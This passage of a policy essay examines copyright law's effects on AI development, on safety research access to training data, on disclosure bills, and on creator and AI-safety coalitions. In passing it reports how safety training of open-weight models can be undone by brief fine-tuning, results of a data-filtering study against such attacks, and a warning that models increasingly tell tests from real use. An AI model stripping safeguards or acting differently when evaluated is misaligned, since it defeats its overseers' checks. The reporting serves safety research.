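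Rights holders and creators deny that the United States must choose between copyright and leadership in AI. In March 2025 more than 400 actors, writers, musicians and other creators wrote to the White House to oppose weakening copyright protection to benefit AI companies. They argued that their industries support more than 2.3 million American jobs and give the country influence abroad. Another reply is that Chinese companies are short of the best chips, and that this matters at least as much as access to text. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on exporting advanced chips to China, not money.

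These replies show that copyright is only one influence on who leads, but a severe judgment remains a concern. An order that several American developers destroy their models, for example, would slow those companies without reducing the supply of chips or text in China.

### What other countries allow

Developers can avoid some copyright rules by training their models in another country. Getty's abandoned claim in London is an example, since British copyright law did not cover copying on foreign servers. Countries with broad copyright exceptions could attract this training.

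Japan has allowed data analysis of copyrighted works since 2019, including for commercial purposes, as long as the aim is not to enjoy the works' expression and the use does not unreasonably harm the rights holder. Its Agency for Cultural Affairs has said that the exception doesn't cover training meant to reproduce a creator's expression. Singapore's exception for computational analysis, described earlier, is similarly broad for developers with lawful access.

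The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether copyright law allows AI training on protected works. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he thought that the exception for text and data mining generally covers training on lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out. He advised the court not to decide this yet, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The opinion doesn't bind the court, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. If the judges eventually agree with him, European law would restrict training less than the Munich rulings alone suggest.

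The EU has also tried to stop developers from gaining an advantage by training elsewhere. Under recital 106 of the AI Act, a developer's required copyright policy should follow EU law wherever the training took place. This applies to open-weight models too. However, a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and the binding article requires only a compliance policy. European officials would also struggle to enforce the Act against a Chinese developer that publishes weights and has no business in Europe.

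In the Suno case, the Munich court went further and used a German rule for collecting societies to claim jurisdiction over training in the United States. It then applied American law and decided that the training was not fair use. It distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's outputs contained recognisable parts of the songs. If higher courts uphold the ruling, moving training abroad would offer less protection from European lawsuits.

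Copyright law also binds Chinese developers. China's 2023 rules on generative AI forbid developers to infringe intellectual property rights when training models. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and block such pictures. It did not order the company to delete training data, because the company had used another developer's model. Later that year, courts in Hangzhou held a platform liable for 30,000 yuan after its users shared small add-on models that produced Ultraman pictures. The courts suggested that training might be lawful if the developer did not aim to reproduce the original expression and did not unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

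| Place | Training on protected works | Memorised works in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Fair use in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, but not in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* | No ruling that a language model is an infringing copy |
| Germany | Exception for text and data mining, with an opt-out | Infringing copies in two Munich rulings, neither of them final |
| United Kingdom | No exception for commercial training | Infringing only if the model contains the work, but Getty has appealed |
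| Japan | Broad exception, including commercial use | No leading ruling |
| Singapore | Broad exception for anyone with lawful access | No leading ruling |
| China | Hangzhou courts suggested it may be lawful | No leading ruling, but a platform was liable for sharing add-on models |

The Chinese rulings weaken the claim that only American companies have to worry about creators' rights. But an award of 30,000 yuan is trivial next to Anthropic's settlement, and a government that wants to lead in AI can encourage its courts to be lenient. Chinese copyright law therefore seems unlikely to slow the country's leading developers much.

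### Slower AI or different developers

On present evidence, copyright liability changes who builds and publishes AI more than it slows AI development. The largest American companies can pay for licences and settlements. Smaller companies and public projects are more likely to stop, keep their models closed or train in a country with a broad copyright exception. The leading open-weight models already come from companies that American courts can reach only indirectly.

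Severe penalties from American courts could still temporarily slow the whole frontier, because American companies make the most capable closed models. The slowdown would last only until developers elsewhere caught up, perhaps four to eight months if they trail by about as much as open-weight models do. An AI-risk advocate would have to decide whether that delay was worth having less careful or less accountable developers in the lead afterwards.

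Rules that apply where a model is sold are harder to escape than rules that apply where it is trained. If the United States and the EU both required developers to respect copyright as a condition of selling there, a Chinese company would have to comply or give up many of its richest customers. Such rules could slow both foreign and domestic developers, but they would have much less effect on a developer that gives its models away or relies on money from its own government.

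## Open research and knowledge of training data

Barnett feared that copyright restrictions would deprive alignment researchers of training data. Copyright may also make it harder for outside safety researchers to find out what data a model was trained on, because developers that fear lawsuits have a reason to hide it. But lawsuits can also force companies to reveal data they would otherwise have kept secret.

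### What safety researchers use training data for

Training data can show where a behaviour came from. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from invented scenarios about a deceptive AI. The company traced the details to transcripts from one of its own safety experiments. It had published the transcripts online, and they had ended up in the model's training data. An outsider without access to that data could have mistaken the behaviour for deceptiveness the model had developed by itself.

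Anyone can compare a model's answers with its training data if the developer publishes the data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released a tool called OLMoTrace in 2025 that searches the training text of its OLMo models for exact matches with their answers. A match doesn't prove that the text caused the answer. To show that it did, researchers have to train one model with the text and another without it.

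Researchers also need to know whether a model's training data included the questions in a test. Suppose a test has 100 questions and 40 of them, with their answers, were in the training data. A model that has memorized those 40 and can solve half of the rest will score 70%, although its real ability is 50%. An inflated score on a test of dangerous knowledge exaggerates the danger, while one on a test of honesty or caution makes the model look safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and published descriptions of safety tests could help them do so. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it assessed adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

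Open data lets outsiders find harmful material. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION's public index of pictures for training image generators and identified links to about a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the index and published a cleaned version the next year. The public index also exposed LAION to copyright claims, because Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued it, could look for his own picture there.

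### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned from its main training text, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can undo these safeguards with a little more training, often just a few hundred small updates to its parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned dangerous material. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, had debated copyright with Barnett in 2022.

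The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens, mostly from a public collection of web pages. They used another language model to extract 6,178 specialised terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods, from thousands of biology papers. The strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version used the same rule in the main stage, but in the final stage it sent suspect documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even the filter that needed the most computing power used less than 1% as much as training did.

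The researchers then gave the models two biology tests, with questions that were harmless in themselves but covered knowledge related to biological weapons. Guessing would score about 25% on each test.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter | Gentler filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, with all the possible answers shown | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| Biology, with each possible answer scored separately | 36% | 24% | 27% |
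| Average of four general tests | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The filters removed much of the hazardous knowledge without reducing general ability. The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training. The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps large in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main difficulty would be getting good text to train on, since the biology and other datasets behind their tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

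Filtering has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if a user or a web search put it in the prompt. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with such prompts. The models were small, and they were tested with multiple-choice questions, which don't measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies. If they are right, filtering may do little to prevent deception or other behaviour that could lead to loss of control.

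This experiment required a corpus that the researchers could inspect and change. They had to search every document, delete some, and train otherwise similar models on the different versions. A researcher who has only a finished model's parameters can do none of this. Companies can do it privately. Several frontier developers say they filter hazardous text, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the results.

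The web pages that O'Brien and colleagues used include a great deal of copyrighted text. The researchers' legal risk is probably low, given the US Copyright Office's favourable view of non-commercial research, but they depended on someone else's willingness to publish the collection. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the openly licensed Common Pile. They would still need to filter out hazardous text, because scientific papers are among the texts most often published under open licences, and these can include hazardous virology papers.

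### Why developers hide their training data

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that fear of lawsuits, especially over copyright, might discourage companies from disclosing their training data. The full *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, added that this secrecy makes third-party safety research harder. The 2026 edition leaves out copyright because its scope was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so it neither repeats nor withdraws the claim. These statements are expert judgements and don't measure how much of the secrecy comes from copyright.

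Meta's papers illustrate how disclosing training data can lead to a lawsuit. In February 2023 the company wrote that it had trained the first Llama model partly on Books3, a collection of pirated books. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* cited that paper when they sued in July. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 and disclosed little more about its training data than that it came from publicly available sources. Meta had probably written the Llama 2 paper before the suit was filed, so the suit is unlikely to explain the change. But other book authors had already sued OpenAI in June, and Meta's lawyers could have anticipated a similar case. Meta may also have wanted to keep useful information from its competitors.

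Shawn Presser, an independent developer, published Books3, a collection of pirated books, in 2020 so that small groups could train on books as OpenAI did. EleutherAI included it in a larger open dataset called the Pile. In August 2023 the website that hosted Books3 removed it after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. The collection then largely disappeared from open use, though companies that had already trained on it kept their models. Copies still circulate, and Cooper and colleagues used the collection in their 2025 study of memorisation. But a university may forbid its staff to download pirated books, and researchers who share the files so that others can check their results risk an infringement claim.

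The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, safety tests and customers. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported improvements in every area but noted that outsiders still couldn't easily tell which copyrighted works companies had used.

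These averages are hard to compare. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and much of the improvement came from information that companies first published in those reports. The next year the researchers changed the questions, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says they raised the standard for several. They also added companies such as xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. Still, some companies did become more secretive. Wan and colleagues found that companies had stopped disclosing facts they had previously published, and Meta's score fell by half.

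Copyright could explain why training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. But they were also very secretive about training compute and how customers used their models, which have little to do with copyright. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95 under the same American copyright law that applies to Meta and OpenAI. Wan and colleagues conclude that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, rather than pressures on the whole industry. However, the legal pressure may not be equal, since a company that has used pirated books has more to hide.

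Competition is also a strong motive for withholding information about training data. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before any authors had sued it over their books, it withheld details of the model's data, hardware and design, citing competition and safety. According to the 2025 safety report, companies often treat training data as commercially sensitive.

In June 2025, two judges found that training on books was fair use. If copyright were the main cause of their secrecy, companies might have become more open afterwards, but the index that December showed no sign of this. This suggests that removing copyright liability would not by itself persuade developers to publish their data. The evidence is weak, because only a few months had passed, neither ruling was final, and companies could still be liable for pirated copies.

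### The ban on bypassing access controls

Copyright law could also obstruct safety testing directly. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Barnett blamed for discouraging security research, bans bypassing digital locks. The software behind a chatbot is a copyrighted work, so a researcher who gets around a login system or an account ban to test the chatbot might break the law.

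Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for one covering "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, such as studying when a system produces biased, sexually explicit or infringing material. A letter from HPC and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited a statement, signed by more than 350 AI researchers and professionals, that legal risk discouraged such work. HPC is the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that supports security research. The US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, also supported an exemption. Opponents replied that the request was too broad and came too early.

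The Librarian refused the exemption. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Copyright Office thought the research was important but found that the obstacles came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from section 1201. If a company closes a researcher's account for asking about weapons, for example, an exemption wouldn't oblige the company to reopen it. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, as saying of the proposed research that "it simply is not within the scope of 1201".

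Some supporters of the exemption welcomed this reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats it as confirmation that the usual techniques for testing AI don't violate section 1201. The NTIA agreed that the section wouldn't apply to most of the research, but thought certain prompts might count as bypassing an access control. Section 1201 therefore seems to burden safety testing more through uncertainty than through a clear prohibition.

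The exemptions granted in 2024 last until October 2027. In that round, researchers had to request new exemptions by August 2023, more than a year before the decision. If the Copyright Office kept to the same timetable, the deadline for the next round fell in August 2026. The Librarian suggested that Congress address research on AI security and trustworthiness instead. Companies could also help now by promising not to ban or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith. None of this affects people who study open-weight models, because they can run them on their own computers without an account.

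### What lawsuits reveal

Lawsuits have revealed more about some training sets than the companies ever published. Each side in an American lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. The public learned the size of Anthropic's pirated library from *Bartz* and the story of Meta's abandoned licence talks from *Kadrey*.

In the New York litigation, OpenAI let the news publishers' experts search its training data on secured computers. The experts had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased some of their work. Safety researchers would value such access, as well as the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI later had to hand over, which could show how people use or misuse a chatbot.

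Confidentiality orders generally prevent plaintiffs' experts in copyright suits from sharing what they see in the training data. The experts also look for their clients' articles, not for test questions or papers about pathogens. What the public learns depends on which documents reach the court record, and a settlement usually ends further disclosure.

Copyright disputes can also lead developers to delete evidence of what their models were trained on. The *Bartz* settlement requires Anthropic to delete its pirated files, which will make it harder to trace Claude's behaviours to particular books. OpenAI deleted two collections of books in 2022, and the authors suing it have tried to find out why. Whatever its reason, a developer that expects to be sued has an incentive to delete questionable data before a court orders it to preserve evidence.

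### Laws that require disclosure

Rights holders want disclosure laws because they can't easily sue over copying they don't know about. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a British survey in which 22% of artists said AI developers had trained on their work and 63% were unsure. British law doesn't require developers to publish which works they used.

The most detailed American proposal is the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act; U.S. Senate, 2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis introduced in February 2026. It would require anyone who trains or releases a generative model to file a notice with the Copyright Office containing a "sufficiently detailed summary" of each copyrighted work in the training data. The Office would publish these notices in an online database. *What They're Saying* (Office of Senator Schiff,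 2026) lists support from more than 25 groups representing creators, and the Copyright Alliance (2026) called the need for transparency urgent.

The bill covers only registered works, which excludes most web pages. Developers would have to file a notice 30 days before releasing a model or using it commercially, even if only inside the company. The public could therefore learn about a powerful model before its release, when the EU's AI Act often doesn't yet apply. The penalties start at $5,000 for each missing notice but can't exceed $2.5 million a year, which Anthropic earned in less than half an hour at its May 2026 rate. A court could also order the developer to stop using a work until it filed the notice, which might matter more than the penalties.

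The bill makes no exception for research. A university that trained a model on a public web collection would have to identify every registered work in it, just as OpenAI would, but with far fewer staff. It would also have to disclose the collection's web address, so rights holders could search the data for infringements. A company with a secret dataset would disclose only summaries. Although the bill is meant to increase transparency, it could therefore make the most open developers the easiest to sue.

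California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a general description of their datasets, including whether they contain copyrighted material and whether the data was bought or licensed. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that disclosure spares creators the difficult task of extracting their works from a model's outputs, but won't protect them if courts decide training is fair use. The AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. The lawsuit is evidence that developers have reasons for secrecy besides copyright.

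The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) criticised the Act's phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" as vague. The European Commission has since issued a template for the summary, which requires large developers to name their main public datasets and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by how much text each supplied, but not to list individual works.

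### Whether these disclosures help safety research

The table compares what each route reveals with what a safety researcher would need to detect one leaked test question.

| Route | What it reveals | Who sees it | Could it reveal a leaked test question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court discovery | Data and internal messages relevant to the claims | Mostly the parties' lawyers and experts | Yes, but the experts have no reason to look |
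| CLEAR Act, if passed | A summary of each registered work | Everyone | Only if someone had registered the test |
| AB 2013 | A general description of the datasets | Everyone | No |
| EU summary | The main datasets and websites | Everyone | Rarely, because it names the website and not the page |

None of the public disclosures would let an outsider repeat the *Deep Ignorance* experiment or check a company's claim to have removed hazardous text. The EU summary comes closest to being useful. If it listed a large archive of biology papers, for example, researchers would know to test the model's knowledge of pathogens.

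A disclosure law written for rights holders is unlikely to give safety researchers what they need. Researchers usually need to search the training text itself and compare models trained on different versions of it. Rights holders have no reason to ask for that, because a novelist, for example, can find out from a list of titles whether a developer copied her book.

Safety researchers don't necessarily need the data to be public. A company could run searches for them and report how many documents contained a given test question, or let approved researchers inspect a sample in a secure room, as OpenAI did for the publishers' experts. Publishing everything could be dangerous, because a list of the documents that a filter had removed could help someone who wanted to build a weapon find useful information. O'Brien and colleagues held back their dataset of filtered text for safety reasons.

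Copyright liability makes it risky for a developer to give safety researchers even limited access to its training data. If a researcher's search turned up thousands of pirated novels, rights holders could demand the results in court. Congress could protect developers by barring plaintiffs from using evidence that came from a safety inspection. That would probably make companies more willing to allow inspections, but creators would lose evidence of the copying they want to expose.

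## Alliances between creators and AI-risk advocates

Creators want to know which works AI developers copied so that they can demand payment, while AI-risk advocates want to know whether the developers' models are dangerous. The two groups often oppose the same companies, and since 2024 they have campaigned for several of the same laws, though most of those campaigns had little to do with copyright.

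### What creators ask for

Creators' organisations mostly ask for consent, credit and payment. The Graphic Artists Guild made these demands in February 2026 when it launched its No Artists, No Art campaign, according to Copyright Alliance's *How Creators and Creative Industries Are Pushing Back Against AI Theft*. The guild also argued that generative AI would decline without artists, because it depends on their work.

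One of the largest American campaigns, Stealing Isn't Innovation, supports fast AI development. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition started by the US record industry, launched it on 22 January 2026. Its declaration calls unlicensed training theft and praises the companies that have bought licences. According to Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026), the signatories believe that "we can have advanced, rapidly developing AI and ensure creators' rights are respected".

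IPWatchdog's *Creators Launch Campaign to Counter Big Tech's Alleged AI Copyright Theft* reports that nearly 800 creators initially backed the campaign. Their demands include the right to keep their work out of AI training altogether. The campaign warns that a flood of poor machine-made material could cause America to lose its lead in AI, but many AI-risk advocates would rather end the race for that lead.

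In Britain, the Creative Rights in AI Coalition has more than 70 members, some of them AI businesses. In *written evidence (AIC0001)* sent to a House of Lords committee in December 2025, the coalition asked for a licensing market that would help both the creative and AI industries grow. It mentioned that transparency about training data would also be relevant to AI safety testing.

The Creators Coalition on AI, which 18 artists launched in December 2025, has closer links to people worried about AI catastrophe. Its founders include the film-maker Daniel Kwan, the producer Jonathan Wang and the actors Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Natasha Lyonne. They want transparency, consent and payment for the use of people's work, as well as job protection, safeguards against deepfakes, and a continuing role for humans in creative work. They describe the project as "not a full rejection of AI", according to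 downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*.

None of these aims concerns catastrophic risk. But Gordon-Levitt and Lyonne had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence two months earlier, and Kwan and Wang helped produce *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary that covers fears that AI could cause human extinction. These personal links don't commit the coalition to a position on superintelligence.

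Matthew Butterick, a typographer and lawyer who has helped sue generative AI companies, objects to the "Luddite" label that critics such as Barnett give to protesting artists. In a 2023 essay he points out that most artists already rely on advanced software, and that he has to know at least four programming languages to run his font business. He would welcome lawful AI tools, and he accepts that new technology displaces some jobs. His main complaint is that companies built many generative AI products by breaking the law.

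A developer could answer that complaint by training lawfully, no matter how powerful its model is. But Butterick also fears that businesses will hand decisions to AI because nobody can hold a machine responsible. A health insurer, for example, might use AI to drop unprofitable customers. Paying artists would not remove that concern. This fear gives him more in common with AI-risk advocates than his copyright claims do.

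### Hollywood's support for SB 1047

In September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. The bill would have required developers of advanced models to share their safety plans with the state's attorney general and to be able to shut the models down. The attorney general could have held developers liable for harm. The Los Angeles Times article *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024) lists the president and chief negotiator of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, among the signatories. The union sent its own letter, as did the National Organization for Women.

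The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Meta and OpenAI opposed it. The artists and the AI-risk advocates were on the same side, though the bill did not address copyright. *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* described the artists' effort as the first organised celebrity campaign for AI rules beyond the entertainment industry's direct interests.

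The artists had already won the protections they wanted for themselves. A week before they published their letter, Newsom signed two bills at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters on digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a person's voice or appearance. According to the union, one bill requires a performer's informed consent and the other protects performers who have died. In their letter, the artists thanked Newsom for signing the bills and argued that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone".

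Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Performers had gained their own protections less than two weeks earlier. Artists kept campaigning for SB 1047 after their own bills were safe, which suggests that many of them cared about the wider danger.

### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Creators feared losing Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which forbids using AI to imitate an artist's voice without permission. AI-safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted states to remain free to regulate frontier developers. Parents also campaigned against the ban, including Megan Garcia, who was suing a chatbot company over her son's death, as PBS News reported.

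Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had worked with her state's musicians for years, briefly agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the main supporter of the ban on state AI laws. The compromise would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws like the ELVIS Act, but only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, warned that states arguably still couldn't enforce those laws, since a law that restrains AI necessarily burdens it.

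Blackburn abandoned the compromise in less than a day. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, she complained that Congress had failed to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorised digital replicas, while the states had acted. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

Cruz said that the compromise had "protected the rights of creative artists" but that "outside interests" had opposed it, according to WPLN, a Nashville radio station. The alliance came close to splitting, because if the compromise had passed and its exemption had worked, musicians would have kept their law while states lost most of their power over frontier AI for five years.

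The vote makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was, because Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once the deal had collapsed. The musicians' influence is also hard to judge. In a statement quoted in Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn credited Tennessee's creative community. The record industry's trade association, RIAA (2025), praised her for protecting artists and rights holders. But 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had also spoken out against the ban, according to Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and*.

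The proposed federal ban on state AI laws would not have directly affected copyright, which is federal law. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a state law, but it protects voices and likenesses, which copyright doesn't cover. AI-risk advocates gained more from the ban's defeat. California passed a law on frontier safety plans in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act followed.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

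On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In the text reproduced by the Center for AI Safety, the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the musician will.i.am, according to Fortune (2025).

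Other artists who signed include Kate Bush, Grimes, Stephen Fry, Gordon-Levitt and Lyonne, according to the Future of Life Institute. Earlier that year, Bush was one of more than 1,000 musicians credited on a silent album protesting a British plan to let AI companies train on copyrighted works without permission.

The superintelligence statement doesn't mention copyright, and the ban it calls for would apply even to a company that had paid for every book in its training data. Almost 65,000 people signed the statement within weeks, but it has no legal force, and companies have continued to train more capable models.

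The Future of Life Institute then helped to build a broader coalition. A meeting in New Orleans in January 2026 led to a declaration, and the institute wrote the preamble, according to its website *Keep The Future Human*. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, an off-switch for powerful systems, and legal liability for developers.

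This time SAG-AFTRA joined as an organisation, alongside PauseAI and ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. Ed Newton-Rex, the composer who organised the silent album, signed as an individual. So did Stephen Casper, who had defended working with artists in his 2022 debate with Barnett.

The declaration's preamble warns of people being "replaced as creators", but its principles don't mention copyright. The closest they come is a right to have one's personal data deleted from training sets, which protects privacy. The Authors Guild, the RIAA and the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, are not listed as supporting organisations.

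Leaving copyright out may have made the coalition easier to build. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and longstanding critic of strict copyright, also signed. He can agree with an actors' union about human control of AI, but might not have signed a demand that developers license everything they copy.

### One bill for both causes

Senator Blackburn's proposed TRUMP AMERICA AI Act made copyright a shared cause for creators and AI-risk advocates, at least nominally. Under the 291-page discussion draft she released in March 2026, unauthorised copying of protected works for AI training would not be fair use, and rights holders could use subpoenas to find out whether a developer had trained on their works.

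The same draft would create a programme at the US Department of Energy to test advanced AI and collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, according to *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026). The draft also includes rules on child safety, political bias in AI systems and the cost of data centres.

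In April, Senator Marsha Blackburn announced support from both camps. Her office's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026) lists the Authors Guild, the Copyright Alliance, RIAA and the Motion Picture Association alongside the AI-safety groups Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI. In their published comments, the creators' groups praised the protection of creators' work, and none mentioned loss of control. The AI-safety groups praised measures on subjects such as national security, model evaluation and help for workers, and none mentioned copyright.

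The draft could slow AI more than any of the lawsuits so far. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) explains that it would also restrict synthetic data: if a developer built a model by distillation, meaning training it on another model's answers, the law would presume that the new model contained copyrighted training material unless the developer rebutted this with clear and convincing evidence. Developers could therefore no longer avoid licences just by having an old model write their training text.

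But the draft's prospects looked poor. Blackburn had not formally introduced the bill when Latham & Watkins wrote about it, and it conflicts with the White House's position that training doesn't violate copyright law. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* notes that the administration wants to leave the question to the courts. Blackburn also presents her plan as a way to win the AI race, so she isn't trying to slow development.

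### Protecting creators but not state safety laws

A federal law could help creators while pre-empting (overriding) state laws against catastrophic risk. Butterick warned about such bargains in new legislation in 2023: "Horses get traded." Three proposals show how this could happen.

| Proposal | What creators would get | What would happen to state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn's summary, December 2025 | A right to sue over training without consent | Federal rules would replace state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI |
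| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Training without permission would not be fair use | Generally applicable laws would survive |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Possible collective licensing and protection against digital replicas | States could no longer regulate AI development |

The first proposal fits the worry best because it would have overridden New York's RAISE Act and California's law on frontier safety plans while giving creators a powerful new legal claim. But it would also have imposed federal duties. National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) describes plans for managing catastrophic risk, regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security, and government evaluations of advanced systems. AI-risk advocates would lose from this exchange only if the federal rules were weaker than the state laws or harder to improve later.

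In its summary of the March draft, Blackburn's office doesn't mention the clause on catastrophic risk. Preserving "generally applicable" laws might not protect the California and New York laws, because both apply specifically to frontier developers.

The White House framework would give creators much less, since the administration considers training lawful. It suggests that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate with AI companies as a group without breaking competition law, which record labels might welcome. AI-risk advocates would lose state regulation of AI development, and the White House opposes creating a new federal regulator to replace it.

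Some federal proposals deal mainly with safety. In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, under which licensed outside organisations would check how large frontier developers managed catastrophic risks (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, 2026). Penalties could reach $1 million a day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so by the fourth day they could exceed New York's maximum fine of $3 million.

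In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act. The original bill would bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws survive, but she had not yet published the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook as*, 2026). Opponents still object to a three-year limit on state action. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Utah legislator Doug Fiefia (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

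That restriction wouldn't obviously affect the ELVIS Act, which doesn't cover audits or incident reports. Musicians had a direct reason to fight the 2025 ban because it threatened almost every state AI law, including those that protected them. They would have much less reason to oppose a ban that covered only frontier safety laws.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described coalitions of this kind in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they made more money when their legal competitors had to close. The two groups didn't need to meet or agree on anything else. The Baptists' moral argument gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws.

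Yandle thought such coalitions also affect what a rule requires. The 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, for example, effectively required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a law against pollution, and mines in the eastern United States kept customers for their high-sulphur coal. Many power stations could have cut pollution more cheaply by burning cleaner coal.

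The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI in 2023. He called sincere AI-risk advocates the Baptists and accused AI executives of being bootleggers who wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. In a campaign for stricter copyright, AI-risk advocates would still be the Baptists, but the bootleggers would be the rights holders. That label is unfair to some of them, since a novelist whose books a company pirated has a moral complaint as well as a financial one.

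The model still helps to predict what kind of copyright law such an alliance would produce. Suppose a record label can choose between a ban on training, which earns it nothing, and a licence that pays it 2% of a developer's revenue. The licence brings in $20 million a year if the developer's annual revenue is $1 billion, and $200 million if it grows to $10 billion. Under the licence, the label would profit from the developer's growth, which an AI-risk advocate might want to prevent.

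### When rights holders sign licences

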